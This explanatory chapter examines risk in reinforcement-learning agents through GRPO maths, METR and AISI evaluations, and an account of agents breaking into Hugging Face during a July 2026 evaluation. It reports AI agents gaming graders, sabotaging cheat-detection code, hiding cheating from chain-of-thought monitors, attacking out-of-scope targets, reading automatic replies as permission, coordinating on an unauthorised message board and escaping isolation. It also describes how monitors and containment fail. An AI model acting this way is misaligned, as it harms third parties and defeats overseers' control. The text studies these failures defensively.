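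The optimum is unknown too. OpenAI tests its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of them before July 2026. If all 198 are impossible, the best achievable pass rate is 78%, and if all are solvable, it is 100%. An agent that passes 70% of the tasks is therefore between 8 and 30 percentage points below the optimum.

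### Training with checked answers

Reinforcement learning works best for language models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. PPO could train on these rewards, but it needs a second network to predict how well each attempt will go. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this by comparing several attempts at the same task:

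$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each pass has a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, usually with PPO's clipping.

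The basic method gives every token in an attempt the same weight. So if an agent deletes somebody's file on the way to a correct answer, training reinforces the deletion as strongly as the answer.

When all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, the task has no effect because there is nothing to compare. For a task with a 1% pass rate, this happens in about 92% of groups. When only one attempt in a group passes, its weight is +2.65, so rare successes on hard tasks have a large influence.

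Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of a large penalty. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 and the eighth breaks something and earns −$c$. The weights are +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth, whether $c$ is 1 or 1,000. The earlier bound on risk relied on a large penalty to keep harm rare, but in a group like this the size of the penalty cancels out. In versions of the method that omit the division, the weights still depend on the size of the penalty.

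### When the check accepts a cheat

An automatic check is a proxy reward, because a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Suppose one of the two passing attempts solved the task and the other copied the expected answer from a file it was not supposed to read. Both attempts have a weight of +1.73. The table shows what changes if the check detects the copying.

| Reward for the cheat | Weight of the honest pass | Weight of the cheat | Weight of each honest failure |
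|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Training discourages a cheat that gets a reward of 0 no more than it discourages an honest failure. The problem is worse on impossible tasks, because only a cheat can pass them, so one undetected cheat among eight attempts gets the full +2.65.

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests of unrelated misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage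 the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behavior in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating largely prevented the wider misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks also reduced the misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. This suggests that the model generalizes less from the cheating itself than from the association between cheating and breaking rules. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but not how common this is in ordinary training.

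Developers can also have a second model check an agent's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that this caught far more cheating than monitoring actions alone. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, it became another proxy for the agent to optimise. After enough training, the agent still cheated, but its reasoning revealed less about the cheating.

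### Three answers from one set of runs

Cheating also affects the measurement of a trained model. The research group METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as using any strategy that exploits bugs in the test or that the task disallows.

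| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest passes, four cheats and three honest failures. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if evaluators exclude them and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which this rate falls to 50%, so the scoring rule can change it greatly. Excluding the cheats also left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

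METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

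### How often an agent attacks the wrong target

AISI has also measured something closer to the risk of a policy. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's test of an OpenAI model before public release. AISI prompted the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The error state was an attack on a target outside that evaluation, in particular a supply-chain attack, which harms its victims through software they rely on. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

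Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. This does not establish that GPT-5.5 never does so, because by the rule of three, even 100 runs without a completed attack would not rule out a rate of 3%.

After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

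#### From a test rate to a rate in use

The 29.2% attack rate comes from situations that AISI chose partly because similar ones had led to trouble before. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The tests with a forklift in the yard on every trip were similar, but here nobody knows how often such situations arise in normal use. If one task in 10,000 put Astra in such a situation, and the attack rate were the same as in the simulation, a million tasks would lead to about 29 attacks. If one task in 100 did, there would be 2,920.

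The rate may also differ outside the simulation, because the model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulated environment. AISI names this simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model might be more careful because it expects to be watched, or less careful because nothing real is at stake.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This result and AISI's can both be true. Suppose that 1% of tasks resemble AISI's, and that on the other tasks Sol breaks a rule in 1% of runs and Astra in 0.5%. Sol's overall rate is then 0.01 × 6.3% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.05%, while Astra's is 0.01 × 29.2% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.79%. In this example, Astra breaks rules less often overall, even though it is almost five times as likely as Sol to attack in tasks like AISI's. After releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note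 to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

#### An evaluation with a live connection

In an earlier AISI evaluation, agents had to break into three connected test networks and were allowed to download tools from the live internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently, so it is not the risk of any one policy.

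According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI intended the permission to cover only the test networks. An evaluator who counts every action outside those networks as an error will find a higher risk than one who counts only violations of an explicit prohibition, so the estimated risk depends on the choice of error states, as it did for the robot at the closed gate.

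### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including an internal research model. The evaluations had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many got around both restrictions. From July 11 to 13, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and, the next day, connected it to the break-in.

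Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation graded its tasks. The team analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that it says were often unreliable.

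The failure rate depends on which agents one counts. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, 3.5% of them joined.

Neither figure supports the usual statistical conclusions, because the runs were not independent. Earlier agents had changed the environment that later ones encountered, and agents' messages influenced the behavior of others. A test of 10,000 isolated agents could have found no attacks and still provided little evidence about 10,000 agents that can interact. Some agents declined to take part, so the same kind of policy in the same environment did not always lead to the same result.

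#### What caused it

OpenAI cautiously infers that reinforcement learning caused the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company found increasing rates of complex cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code, in the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training then reinforced this behavior, which "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more frequent during training, and OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

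The group-relative weights show how such reinforcement would work, but two rising curves from one training run do not isolate its effect. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have succeeded more often at things it would have tried anyway. A better test would be to train two copies of the same starting model, one with exploitable tasks and one without, and compare them in a sealed evaluation. The Anthropic experiment made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, so it provides no independent check of OpenAI's explanation.

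Other causes are easier to establish. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Safeguards also mattered. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Both conditions used the same network, which illustrates why risk depends on both the policy and its environment.

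The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the answer that the grader would accept, but in their written reasoning they assumed a further check that OpenAI had never implemented. The earlier test for telling failures apart treats a bad outcome without a higher stated reward as a sign of a failure to generalize. Here, behavior that can earn reward in training had carried over to a situation where it earned none.

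### Which methods carry over

Methods that treat the policy as a black box and count outcomes still work, within limits, for language-model agents, but methods that start from a table of transition probabilities do not.

| Method | What it requires | Use with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Independent runs of a fixed policy | Valid for isolated agents |
| Targeted testing | A way to produce dangerous situations | Finds failures |
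| Importance sampling | The frequency of those situations in use | No reliable correction |
| Separate limit on harm | Detection of harm in each run | As good as the monitor |
| Shield | The probability of harm after each action | Filters without a proven bound |
| Model checking | Every state and transition probability | Only for simplified models |
| Distance from the optimum | The optimal return | Usually unknown |

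The nearest equivalents of a shield are classifiers that block certain outputs, restrictions on what commands can access, and monitors that can stop a run. OpenAI says that its current monitor, had it been running on these evaluations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring for the retrospective review, when it already knew about the incident, so a new kind of failure might be harder to catch.

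Unlike the shield in RECREG, these safeguards have no total risk budget, because nobody can calculate how much risk each action adds. Longer tasks make the problem harder because a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

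### Pauses and the case for a training run

After the July incident, OpenAI treated training itself as a source of risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff tested smaller runs. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

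Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared before the end of the year. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test of the model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the safeguards that public versions have. The break-in was the assigned task, so the result measures how much damage an unauthorised attack could do but does not measure how often the model would start one.

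OpenAI demanded more evidence before its largest run could proceed, which is close to asking for a safety case for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of deployment. AISI's wider 2024 definition also covers the context in which a system is trained. The wider definition matters because the July attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

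A safety case for a training run cannot rest mainly on tests of the policy, because every update produces a new policy. By the rule of three, evaluators would need 3,000 test runs without a failure after each update to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, or 30 million test runs over 10,000 updates. Developers can test occasional checkpoints instead, but then they need an argument that the untested versions in between are also safe. Training can change behavior suddenly, as it did in the simulated traffic tasks.

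The argument therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring, which stay in place while the policy changes. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of dangerous attempts and the monitor misses 5% of dangerous attempts. If the two failures are independent, 0.05% of dangerous attempts get through. If the monitor runs on only half of the workloads, the figure rises to about 0.5%. In July, the monitors did not run at all on the evaluations concerned. Independence is also doubtful, because AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could both become less reliable as models improve. Multiplying the two failure rates would then understate the risk.
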